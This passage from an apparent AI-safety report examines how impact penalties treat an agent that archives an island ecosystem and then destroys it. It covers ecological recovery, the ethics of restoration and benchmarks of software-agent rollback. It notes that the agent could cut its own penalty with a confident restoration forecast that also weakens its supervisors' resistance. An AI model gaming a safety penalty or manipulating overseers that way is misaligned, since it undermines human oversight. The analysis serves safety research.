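Jones and Schmitz (2009), in *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, reviewed 240 studies of ecosystems after disturbances such as logging, farming and oil spills. Every measured variable had recovered in 83 studies, some had in 90, and none had in 67. Forests that recovered took 42 years on average. The review concluded, optimistically, that most ecosystems can recover within decades to half a century if people want them to. The 50 years in the island model would fit that conclusion, at least for a damaged forest.

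Later reviews that compared recovering sites with undamaged ones were less encouraging. *Structural and functional loss in restored wetland ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) examined 621 restored or created wetlands. Even a century after the work, measures of plant and animal life were still on average 26% lower than in undamaged wetlands, and measures of chemical cycles, mainly carbon storage in the soil, were 23% lower.

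Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, extended the comparison to 3,035 plots on land and in water. During recovery, these plots had 46 to 51% fewer organisms and 27 to 33% less species diversity than undamaged ones, and their carbon and nitrogen cycling was lower by about a third or more. These are averages over the recovery period, so they don't rule out a complete recovery later.

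The reviews disagree partly because they define recovery differently. A study that measures only tree cover can report full recovery before the soil has regained its carbon. Similarly, the island agent's forecast of 0.9 could be correct for vegetation cover and far too high for the rest of the ecosystem.

### Two stable conditions

Removing the cause of damage does not always bring the old ecosystem back. Some ecosystems can settle into either of two lasting states under the same external conditions, which ecologists call alternative stable states. Shallow lakes are the standard example. A clear lake can absorb more and more fertiliser from nearby farms with little visible change, then suddenly turn murky. If the farmers cut back to the amount they used just before the change, the lake stays murky.

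Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, describe this with a short equation. With simple numbers filled in, one version is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}$$

Here *x* is the amount of nutrient in the water, *a* is the inflow from the farms, and *b* is the rate at which the lake loses nutrient. The last term is the nutrient that the lake bed releases. It is small while the water is clear and grows quickly once *x* is high.

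Suppose *b* is 0.52. As the inflow *a* rises slowly from zero, the lake stays clear until *a* reaches about 0.073, and then *x* jumps to a much higher level. To clear the water again, the farmers have to cut the inflow below about 0.020, roughly a quarter of the level that made it murky. If *b* is less than 0.5, even stopping the inflow completely won't clear the water, because the lake bed alone keeps it murky.

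Something similar could happen on the island. Seabirds carry nutrients from the sea to the land in their droppings. Without the birds, the soil might become poorer, and plants that tolerate poor soil might spread over the open ground where the birds used to nest. The island would then no longer suit seabirds, and a few dozen cloned ones might be too few to change it back. This is a risk rather than a prediction, because researchers disagree about how common such switches are outside lakes.

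In the four-state model, an emptied island stays the same until somebody rebuilds it, so an attempt that starts after 60 years has the same chance of success as one that starts at once. On a real island, the plants and soil would keep changing after the animals had gone, and the chance of success would probably fall with each year of delay. The archived survey would also no longer match the island.

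### Values for the island model

These cases suggest rough ranges for *p*, the chance that rebuilding succeeds, and *T*, the years it takes. The last column shows the AUP penalty for destroying each thing while holding an archive of it, with the same settings as before and one auxiliary reward for that thing's existence. For comparison, the penalty was 0.18 under the island agent's forecast and would be 0.67 with a worthless archive.

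| What is rebuilt | Chance of success | Years | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seed crop | 0.9 to 0.99 | 2 to 15 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| One mammal species | 0 to 0.5 | 20 or more | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| A whole ecosystem | No defensible figure | 40 to more than 100 | No defensible figure |

The figures for a crop are for healthy seeds stored for about a decade, with an organisation able to regrow them. Two years is enough to regrow a small batch of an easy cereal, and ICARDA expected to need about 15 years for its entire collection. The ICARDA withdrawals provide very little evidence about seeds that have spent a century in a freezer without anyone regrowing them.

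The range for a mammal is mostly judgement. The lower end is zero because nobody has yet brought back a mammal species from frozen cells after its last member died. The upper end comes from reintroductions of living animals, fewer than half of which succeed. Animals produced from frozen cells would probably not do better, although they might on an island free of the original threat. Twenty years is a guess at the fastest programme for a species that matures early and has a common relative to act as surrogate, and a rhino would take much longer.

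Even at the favourable end of that range, the penalty for one mammal species is twice the penalty the island agent calculates for the whole ecosystem.

In the reviews of ecosystem recovery, the forests that recovered took about forty years on average, and the wetlands had still not fully recovered after a hundred. Both figures come from places that had living remnants, so an emptied island would probably take longer. If rebuilding took a century, the penalty would be 0.22 even if success were guaranteed, which is more than the agent's 0.18.

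Nobody can yet check a forecast of the chance of success, whether it is 0.9 or 0.1, because there is no record of attempts. The 83 complete recoveries out of 240, or about 0.35, don't provide an estimate, because those ecosystems regrew largely from what had survived in or around them. Multiplying the chances for separate species doesn't work either, because nobody knows those chances or how strongly they depend on each other. An estimate of zero would also claim too much, since nobody has tried and failed. To start a record, somebody would have to clear a small site, rebuild it from stored material and compare the result with what was there before.

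## If an ecosystem could be rebuilt, what would its destruction still cost?

Suppose the agent were right that an archive would bring the island back in 50 years. If it made the archive and then emptied the island, its AUP penalty would be 0.12, compared with 0.67 without the archive. Its penalty under undiscounted relative reachability would be zero. These penalties are fair only if the main harm in destroying an ecosystem is that people can never have it again.

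### The case for a low penalty

The best argument that this is the main harm comes from environmental economics and rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more about what they want. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its net benefit, which generally justifies some restriction on the project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. According to the OECD, the effect occurs only when the values are uncertain, the action is irreversible, and people may learn more.

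A version for the island needs only two periods. Suppose an empty island is worth 10 units in each period because no animal suffers there. A living island is worth nothing in the first period. At the start of the second, people find out whether they value it highly, and the probability that they do is 0.25. If they do, it is worth 60 units in that period. Otherwise it is worth nothing.

| Plan | Expected value |
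|---|---|
| Keep the island alive in both periods | 15 |
| Empty it at once, with no archive | 20 |
| Keep it alive, then decide | 22.5 |
| Empty it at once with a perfect archive, then decide | 32.5 |

A planner who compares only the first two plans empties the island. Waiting is better because people can then keep the island if they value it and empty it if they don't. Economists call the difference between 15 and 22.5 quasi-option value, the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

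With a perfect archive, there is no reason to wait, because people get the benefit of an empty island in the first period and can still have the ecosystem back in the second. If a failed attempt at rebuilding just leaves the island empty, an archive with a one-in-five chance of working would make destroying the ecosystem now as good as waiting. So if the only thing that matters is that people can still choose, the penalty should fall as the chance of rebuilding rises, and it will be wrong only if the forecast is wrong.

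The example favors the agent, though, because it gives the living island no value in the first period and assumes that rebuilding takes no time. If rebuilding took half of the second period, a restored island would be worth 30 instead of 60, and the archive would need a better than even chance of working.

The argument also assumes that options are what people lose. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) distinguishes two things environmentalists mean by "irreversible". One is the loss of flexibility, which option value measures. The other is the loss of something different in kind from whatever might replace it. Sunstein thinks the first meaning fits climate change best and the second fits the extinction of species best.

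### If most wild lives are bad

Some people believe that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than good, largely because so many die young. They would see 50 years without animals as a benefit of the plan. If the island normally holds 10,000 animals, that absence prevents 500,000 animal-years of life. For them, the rebuilding needs justifying, because if it succeeded, such lives would start again.

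Kasperbauer (2017) supports part of this on different grounds. He argues that the most serious challenge to reviving the passenger pigeon, and many other species, is that revival seems to involve significant suffering for individual animals. A cloned bucardo, for example, died within minutes of birth. This objection is to the process of revival, so even someone who thinks most wild lives are good could accept it.

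The broader claim about wild lives is much harder to establish, since nobody knows how to tell whether a seabird's average year is good or bad on balance. If the claim is right, leaving the animals alive until people know more could also do irreversible harm. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way, and an afternoon spent playing tennis never comes back. The same is true of a year that an animal spends starving. A perfect archive would let people who are unsure wait with the island empty instead, but whether that is better depends on whether the animals' lives are good on balance, which is still unknown.

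### The animals and the missing years

The animals on a restored island make up for the ones the agent killed only if one life can replace another. If all that counts is the total good and bad in all lives, a later animal with an equally good life fully replaces one that was killed. If each animal has a claim of its own, the dead animals have lost everything, and nothing that happens 50 years later compensates them.

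Suppose the 10,000 animals would have lived another five years on average. Then about 50,000 of the missing 500,000 animal-years would have been lived by animals the agent killed, and the other 450,000 by animals that were never born. Someone who counts total welfare would include all 500,000, as a loss if those years would have been good and as a gain if they would have been bad. Someone who counts only harm to existing animals would include the 50,000 and any pain the clearance caused.

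Interim loss, which is what the world goes without until an ecosystem is fully restored, also affects people. In Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982), a mining company wants to clear coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. It promises to restore them afterwards and argues that the loss is "merely temporary". Even if the dunes do recover, a 60-year-old who loved them would almost certainly never see them restored.

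People who would never visit also lose something. Sunstein notes that many would pay to preserve a remote island and its ecosystem just so that it exists, and that US federal courts have told agencies to consider this "existence value" when they assess damage to natural resources. That value would be lost for the 50 years without the island. Option value doesn't capture this loss because it covers only the ability to have the island later.

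### Does the island's history matter?

Elliot's own objection to the mining company applies even if restoration succeeds completely. He imagines a restored area where close inspection reveals no sign of mining, and argues that something valuable is still missing. He calls the opposing claim, that a restored area has its full value back, the restoration thesis.

Elliot compares restored nature with forged art. In his example, somebody promises him a Vermeer for his birthday but gives him an exact replica of one that no longer exists. He is disappointed when he finds out, though he can't see any difference, because he values a painting partly for who made it and when. He thinks people similarly value a wild place for its unbroken connection with a past that humans did not shape. An engineer might reply that two places alike in every detail must be equally valuable. Elliot answers that the engineer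 is assuming, without proof, that only the present condition of a place can affect its value. If a thief secretly replaced a real Vermeer with a perfect copy, the owner would have lost something without knowing it.

Elliot does not think that everything natural is good, since disease is natural, and he accepts that turning barren land into something richer may be an improvement. He also says that his argument doesn't settle whether a mine should go ahead, because other considerations may outweigh the loss. Someone who believes that wild animals' lives are mostly suffering could accept Elliot's whole argument and still want the island emptied.

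A related objection, associated with the philosopher Eric Katz, is that people who rebuild nature can produce only artefacts. *The moral implications of de-extinction* lists it among the main moral concerns about bringing extinct species back.

Light (1998) rejects the comparison with art in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, and argues that malicious restoration should be judged separately. Offering to restore a place in order to get permission to destroy it would presumably count as malicious, and making an archive to cut a penalty looks quite similar. Campbell also criticizes the comparison, pointing out that living things naturally reproduce and die, while landscapes do not. A painting has to be the same object to keep its value, but a population of seabirds replaces all its members every few decades. Elliot's argument therefore seems stronger for the island as a place than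 for any species on it.

### Is it the same species?

A species can survive the death of all its present members if they leave descendants. Philosophers disagree about whether it can also survive a period when only an archive exists.

Julien Delord thinks an extinct species can't be brought back. Piotrowska (2018), in *Meet the new mammoth, same as the old?*, quotes him at length before arguing against him. Delord compares a species to a single organism. Once the last member dies, nothing that was part of the species remains, so the species is as dead as an organism whose organs have stopped working. He thinks an animal grown from the species' stored cells or genetic information begins something new, however similar it looks. On Piotrowska's reading, he would say the same even of an animal produced from the original species' frozen egg and sperm.

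Piotrowska agrees with Delord that membership of a species depends on an unbroken line of descent, and that resemblance is neither necessary nor enough. But she denies that a gap between living members breaks the line. In an example she takes from the philosopher Alastair Gunn, a plant's whole population dies each winter and leaves only seeds, yet nobody says that a new species appears every spring.

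Delord could reply to this example that a seed contains a living embryo, so the species never ran out of living members. Gunn also imagined an animal that survives the winter only as unfertilised eggs and sperm, which is closer to the case of frozen storage. It seems odd to say that such an animal dies out every autumn. If it doesn't, a species could also survive as frozen eggs and sperm while no animals are alive. A genome sequence on a disk is a harder case, because no physical part of any animal is left.

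Siipi and Finkelman (2017), in *The extinction and de-extinction of species*, conclude that whether an extinction can be reversed depends on what people mean by "species" and "extinction". If a species is a group of organisms that resemble each other, scientists could reverse an extinction. On another view they discuss, the new animals are copies that do not belong to the original species, so extinction remains final. A designer who writes "species present" into a model of the island has therefore adopted one of these views, probably without noticing.

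### Which losses the penalties could register

With a perfect archive, both penalties treat people's ability to choose as almost completely preserved. They could register most of the other losses, but only if a designer includes those losses in the state description or the auxiliary rewards.

| Loss | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| The years without an ecosystem | Only with discounting | If a reward counts intact years |
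| The animals killed | If states distinguish individual animals | If a reward depends on those animals |
| Pain during the clearance | No, once it is over | If a reward tracks pain |
| The island's unbroken history | If the state records the past | If a reward depends on that record |
| The original species, if Delord is right | If the state records descent | If a reward depends on descent |

AUP is well suited to measuring interim loss, and its whole penalty of 0.12 comes from the 50 missing years. Relative reachability gives 0.20 with a discount factor of 0.99 a year. These penalties are low partly because they compare 50 missing years with an endless future with the island intact. Raising the AUP discount factor from 0.996 to 0.999 would reduce its penalty for the same 50 years to 0.03.

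Individual animals pose a different difficulty because they would have died anyway. Suppose the designer adds a second auxiliary reward, for a particular tortoise with 20 years left to live. Killing it removes all of that reward, but the total penalty rises only from 0.12 to 0.16, because 20 years is short compared with the time an ecosystem could last. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability penalizes the tortoise's death only for the first 20 years, since after that the tortoise would be dead in the baseline too. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty never fades, but the agent also incurs a penalty for every animal that dies of old age.

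History is even harder to represent. Elliot claims that two islands can be identical today and differ in value because of how they came about. A description of only what is on the island now cannot capture this, however detailed it is, so the designer has to add a record of the past. In the six-state model, which includes such a record, even a perfect archive leaves an undiscounted relative reachability penalty of 0.33. An AUP agent whose auxiliary rewards depend on camera images would, like the owner of the fake Vermeer, be unable to tell the copy from the original.

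Neither penalty treats the absence of animals as a benefit. Adding an auxiliary reward for the absence of suffering would hardly change the result, because an agent that does nothing this year can still empty the island next year. Someone with a suffering-focused view would have to put the benefit in the task reward. They might also object that both penalties give credit for the ability to bring the animals back, an ability they see no reason to want.

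### Does a promise of restoration weaken restraint?

Even if a rebuilt island would be just as good, people who expect to be able to repair damage may take less care to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. Banks and Hochuli (2025) warn in *Dire wolf 'de-extinction' promotes false hope* that reviving species could become "an ultimate offset for any environmental impact".

Events in the United States seemed to confirm this almost at once. Salon (2025) reports that on 7 April 2025, the day Colossal announced its dire wolves, the Department of the Interior sent the White House a proposal to weaken the Endangered Species Act. Two days later the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, held a town hall for staff worried about the law. According to Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes*, he said that people in anguish over losing a species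 now had a chance to bring it back, and could "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal". Burgum was using revival as an argument against protection, but the remark doesn't show that revival changed his mind, since the proposal was already under way.

Lean, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard*, ran the first experiment on whether the promise of revival affects the public in this way. They recruited 375 US adults online and analysed the answers of the 363 who passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each person read one of four stories in which a building project would wipe out a species. Half read about a port and highway that would destroy the last breeding ponds of the dusky gopher frog, and half about a desalination plant for an AI server centre that would destroy the last habitat of the salt marsh harvest mouse. To make up for the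 extinction, the company promised either to conserve other threatened species or to store the animal's DNA and recreate it later in a related species.

Participants then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for three of them.

| Statement | Frog: conserve others | Frog: recreate | Mouse: conserve others | Mouse: recreate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
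| The project's benefits outweigh this extinction | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.65 | 4.03 |
| This kind of compensation would justify causing an extinction | 3.25 | 3.18 | 2.88 | 3.21 |
| More projects that cause extinctions would be acceptable | 3.11 | 3.05 | 2.95 | 3.33 |

The promise to recreate the species made no statistically significant difference to any of these ratings. But with about 180 people in each group and answers this varied, the study would usually detect a difference of half a point and could easily miss a smaller one. The differences for the mouse were 0.3 to 0.4 points, all in the worrying direction.

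The study also can't show how participants would have answered if the company had promised nothing, because all of them read about some form of compensation. It shows only that a promise of revival did no more to excuse extinction than a promise to protect other species.

Lean and colleagues did find that 51.9% of participants who thought genetic engineering could recreate the species judged the extinction justified, compared with 16.7% of those who doubted it or were unsure. The study can't show whether believing in revival makes people more willing to accept extinction, or whether people who already accept extinction find it convenient to believe in revival. The researchers recommend that companies stop describing edited animals as the extinct species, in case the belief does make people more accepting of extinction.

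Other evidence gives some reason for optimism. Lean and colleagues compare their result with studies of geoengineering, large-scale technical measures against climate change. Most of those studies found that hearing about geoengineering does not weaken people's support for cutting emissions. Some found that it strengthens that support, and a few found that it weakens it. Dotson, in *What Is 'De-Extinction' Really For?*, suggests that revival projects could win conservation new supporters, who would then want habitats for the revived animals.

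An impact penalty responds to the forecast by design, so the study is more relevant to the agent's supervisors. If belief does drive acceptance, an agent that shows them a confident forecast of 0.9 could weaken their resistance while lowering its own penalty.

### When might ending a species be justified?

An agent that empties the island would deliberately drive any species found only there to extinction. Kaebnick and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* that it may occasionally be acceptable for people to do this, "but only extremely rarely".

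The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, by four of the same authors, explains their reasoning. They think eradicating a species requires very strong moral reasons, beyond economic benefit alone, as well as decisions made with local communities and a careful analysis of the environmental effects. Most of the group supported eradicating the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals and often kill them. They did not support eradicating the mosquitoes that carry malaria, although these cause far more human suffering. People can fight malaria by attacking the parasite inside the mosquito, but the group saw no way to end the suffering screwworms cause without eliminating the fly.

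The screwworm case may soon need a decision. According to Entrepreneur's *A Dallas Biotech Says It Can Wipe Out the Flesh-Eating Screwworm* (2026), Colossal Biosciences now proposes to eradicate the fly with a gene drive, a genetic edit that nearly all offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Colossal acknowledges that US regulators have never cleared a gene drive for open release.

The same reasoning counts against the island plan. In the screwworm case, the suffering of domestic animals moved the group most, and the essay expresses doubt that people have the same obligation to wild ones. Someone with a suffering-focused view would reject that distinction but would still have to consider the alternatives. The agent could take gentler measures, such as treating diseases or limiting births, whether or not there is a frozen archive.

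## How often do saved copies let software agents undo their actions?

Some software agents already rely on saved copies much as the island agent relies on its archive. These agents are language models that can edit files, run commands and send messages. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design for controlling them. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, setting or database, a component called Chronicle saves a copy of it, known as a snapshot. If somebody later finds that the action did harm, the system can restore the saved copy. Fokou concludes that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible".

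Fokou makes an exception for effects outside that domain, such as sent emails, published messages and requests to another company's service. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email, so the design has a human approve irreversible actions of this kind beforehand.

Saved copies should be at least as reliable in software as anywhere else, because a computer can copy a file exactly and restore it in a fraction of a second. In tests, restoring a copy works when nothing else has changed, but it often fails or does new damage once somebody has edited the same file or the action has affected another system.

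In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) state the limit more generally, writing that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". An agent can always discard part of its working memory and resume from an earlier point, but it can't always return the world to an earlier state. They give deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action. Making a backup first would therefore put the same deletion in a milder class, which is how the island agent reasons about its archive. This reclassification is justified only if the backup works, and their experiments did not test that, because they used simulated tools and assigned each action's class in advance.

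### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What it means | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1: restorable | The agent can bring back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
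| R2: compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask first, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

R1 has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is acting must already be authorised to restore it without another person's help. The changed version must not have been seen, received or acted on by any outsider. A log of changes might meet only the first requirement. An action that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

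Few actions qualify as restorable (R1). Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 31 restorable and 115 irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31 restorable tools, mostly by approving ratings an AI system had proposed. Only one of the 31 kept its label, while 15 moved to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible.

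Even the two people who wrote the definitions could not apply "restorable" consistently to ordinary software tools. Some of their disagreement was about whether an automatic notification counts as an outsider seeing the change. The check was not independent, since they were applying their own definitions.

### When somebody has edited the file since

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular recoveries work. In the file test, an agent edited a text file after the researchers saved a copy, and in some cases another person then edited it too. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restores the whole saved file, and the second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third is a merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to reverse only what the agent changed.

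| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if untouched | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Nothing restored, later work kept |

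Each result was the same for all four tested versions of the file. In another case, the system could not save a copy before the agent's edit, and it held back the edit every time.

The copy was perfect throughout. In the first column, the restored file matched the original exactly, which is why it was missing a colleague's work. A test that compared the file only with its starting state would have recorded complete success, and an impact penalty with a starting-state baseline would have measured zero deviation.

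The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database's original contents but erased the user's row, in both tests. Undoing failed differently in Git, which records a project's history as a series of saved steps called commits. The documented way to undo the agent's commit is to go back one commit. When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, doing so removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, again in both tests, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk. A guard that checked for later work avoided the damage in both systems, but only by refusing to undo anything.

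In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of agents that modify their own setup, such as their prompts, settings and tools. In each of 300 tasks, an agent made one change, a legitimate second change followed, and the aim was to undo only the first.

| Method | Second change in a different component | Second change in the same component |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
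| Snapshot of only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo, where a language model writes the undo procedure | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot was bound to score zero, because restoring everything also removes the second change. The narrower snapshot worked every time when the two changes were in different components, but only about half the time when they shared one. It also took up less than a sixth of the storage, so a larger backup is not always better.

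Users have run into this problem outside the laboratory. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user who ran the undo command in Aider, a coding agent, to remove a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes.

### What the saved copy leaves out

A copy can also be incomplete without anyone noticing until they need it. Undoing a Git commit worked in ordinary cases, but if the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, the undo restored the files but not Git's record that the merge was under way. In the database, deleting a new table sometimes left behind an empty internal table that hadn't existed before.

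Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and tried to recover the text in three browsers. Their success depended heavily on how they went about it.

| Draft | Opening the page again | Reopening the closed tab |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, never saved | Lost in all three | Recovered in Chromium and Firefox, lost in Safari |
| Formatted-text editor, never saved | Lost in all three | Lost in all three |
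| Saved on the computer at every change | Recovered in all three | Recovered in all three |
| Saved once, after the first edit | First edit only | Recovered in Chromium and Firefox, first edit only in Safari |

Each result held for two different drafts, tested twice. Even the draft saved at every change was empty when the researchers reopened Chromium or Firefox under a separate user profile, because that profile had no access to text saved under the first.

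Other recovery systems have similar gaps. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working folder by removing files the agent created and bringing back those it deleted, but only for paths the system tracks. According to *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), even a complete and consistent snapshot may contain a document that had already failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Somebody has to judge whether the saved state is still worth restoring. Similarly, an island survey made in a drought year might record an unusually small seabird colony as normal.

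Waghmare and Sufi chose their cases to test particular claims about recovery, so we can't estimate from their results how often such failures occur in everyday use.

### When there is no snapshot to restore

Often an agent has no usable copy and has to work out a repair itself. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fault called a lost acknowledgement. For example, an agent's payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent tries again, it pays twice.

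The researchers ran every task with and without the fault. The agents completed 83.5% of the runs without the fault. On tasks they could complete without it, they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. These figures come from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They don't measure restoration from a backup, which the researchers left out of the comparison because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment or cloud service.

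Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did worse in a follow-up, recovering about 21% and 22% of the time when they just retried. Attaching a label to each request, so that a service could recognise a repeat, raised this to only 33% for both, because only some of the simulated services could read the labels. When the researchers gave every service that ability, recovery rose to 97%. Recovery depended mainly on what the services supported, and much less on the model.

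In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied mistakes that agents had made on their own. Before testing any model, they tried to determine whether each of 129 errors could be repaired. They repaired 57, proved from the software's code that 15 could not be repaired, and could not settle the other 57. Twelve models then took over from the moment just after each error. The best completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with guidance on what to repair. A complete recovery also required finishing the original task, so agents fixed more errors than these figures suggest. But of the 57 errors that the researchers had repaired, 12 were never corrected by any model.

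Ten of the twelve models had openly available weights, and stronger models may do much better. With guidance, GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 of 18 recoveries in one group of customer-service tasks with known repairs.

Both penalties assume the agent follows the best possible policy. For the 57 errors with a working repair, undiscounted relative reachability would therefore count the corrected state as fully reachable, even if the agent never found the repair. SecondChance measures how far real agents fall short of that policy.

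Agents sometimes fail to undo a change because they lack the right tool. In the EvoUndo study, agents made 478 useful changes to their own setup, but the undo procedures for 197 of them failed. With only a basic set of undo operations, the agent fixed none of the 197 after general feedback on the failures, and 38 after feedback that showed exactly what it had failed to restore. With a larger set, which could for example restore the order of a list, it fixed 180 after general feedback alone.

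### The wider record

Few researchers have measured recovery. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 include any way of rolling back, and none of those reports how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost or what resources it takes. The 27 also cover three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's own memory, undoing a half-finished task, and reversing effects on the outside world, which is the rarest. Interest is growing. The share of surveyed works that include rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026, and the benchmarks described above appeared after the survey.

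Ding and colleagues add that a rollback can itself do harm. When an agent returns to an earlier point, it may repeat a payment because its restored memory predates the first one.

Hapuarachchi found 128 public reports of people relying on a recovery feature in a coding agent or similar system.

| Feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved point | 27 | 1 |
| Undoing or rolling back changes | 15 | 1 |
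| Reading a log of what happened | 25 | 7 |
| All eight types of feature | 128 | 19 |

Of the remaining 109 reports, 54 describe a partial recovery, 45 a failure, and 10 are unclear. These counts can't be read as failure rates, because most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and people seldom post there to say that undo worked. The same bias affects the comparison between features, but less. Logs did better than saved copies, apparently because they let a person see what had gone wrong and repair it. None of the 38 systems in everyday use offered a way to compensate for effects that an agent had already had on outside systems.

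### From files to islands

None of these percentages is an estimate of *p*, the island agent's chance of rebuilding, because many of the failures came from agents that missed a repair or repeated a payment, and a team restoring an island would fail for other reasons. The conditions for recovery apply to the island better than the percentages do. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. They list what a sound claim of restoration requires, and each item has a counterpart on the island.

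| Requirement | How the island plan could fail it |
|---|---|
| A complete record of the earlier state | Nobody sampled a soil fungus that the shrubs depend on |
| Authority to restore it | A government refuses to let anyone release cloned animals |
| A route back that someone has tested | Nobody has rebuilt an ecosystem from stored material |
| Protection for later changes | People have settled on the island, or new species have |
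| No effects outside | Predators on nearby islands starved when the seabirds stopped coming |

Later changes are probably harder to handle on an island than in a file. A merge can keep a colleague's paragraph because the agent edited a different one. After 50 years, new plants would be growing in the soil that the old ones need, and new animals might be eating what the old ones ate. This is more like two people editing the same line, where both careful methods in the file test left the decision to a person.

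Software has two advantages that the island plan lacks. The first is exact copying. A saved file is the same as the original in every way that matters to its user, and a computer can confirm this immediately by comparing the two. The island archive holds only materials for building an ecosystem. A software backup can fail even when the copy is perfect, and the island plan faces most of the same obstacles without a perfect copy.

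The second advantage is quick, repeatable trials. In the EvoUndo study, testing each undo procedure in 20 different situations instead of 2 cut the rate of false passes, in which a procedure passed and then failed elsewhere, from 16.8% to zero. The stricter test also rejected some procedures that would have worked. Restoring a snapshot took less than a tenth of a millisecond. By comparison, twenty trials of the island plan would take a thousand years if run one after another, and running them all at once would require emptying twenty islands.

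Unlike files, ecosystems can repair part of the damage themselves. Seeds blow in, and seabirds sometimes return to an abandoned colony. This recovery happens only if living populations survive within reach, and it doesn't depend on the archive.

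## How could a penalty give credit only for demonstrated reinstatement?

A designer could calculate *p*, the chance that rebuilding will succeed, from completed attempts at rebuilding instead of relying on the agent's estimate. The designer would set *p* low enough that luck alone is unlikely to explain the results. If nobody has completed an attempt, *p* is zero, and the penalty gives the archive no credit for a future rebuild, however confident the agent is.

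The rule uses zero to put the burden of producing evidence on whoever wants to empty the island. Zero isn't meant as a forecast, and would be too strong as one. No published penalty seems to combine all the parts of this rule, though a few learning agents and one area of US environmental law use some of them.

### From trials to a number

Suppose that *n* trials have taken place and all of them succeeded. The rule uses the chance of success at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

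$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p_L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

*p*_L is a 95% lower confidence bound. After one success it is only 0.05, because a method that works one time in twenty would produce a single success 5% of the time. After five straight successes it is 0.55, and it takes 29 to reach the 0.9 that the island agent assumed from the start.

The table shows how this changes the penalty for emptying the island while holding an archive. Rebuilding still takes 50 years. The discount factor is 0.99 for relative reachability and 0.996 for AUP, which has one auxiliary reward for an intact ecosystem and a weight of 0.67.

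| Successful trials, no failures | Lower bound on *p* | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

After thirty successes, both penalties are close to the values the agent's own forecast had given, so a method that works eventually gets credit. Failures delay that credit. Four successes in five trials give a bound of 0.34 and a relative reachability penalty of 0.39.

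A best estimate would give too much credit when there are few trials. The plain success rate is 100% after one success. Another common estimate, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes, is 0.5 for an untried method, which would give the island agent more than half of the credit it claimed. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and a designer might want a higher one for an island with species found nowhere else. At 99%, five successes give a lower bound of 0.40, and reaching 0.9 takes 44 successes.

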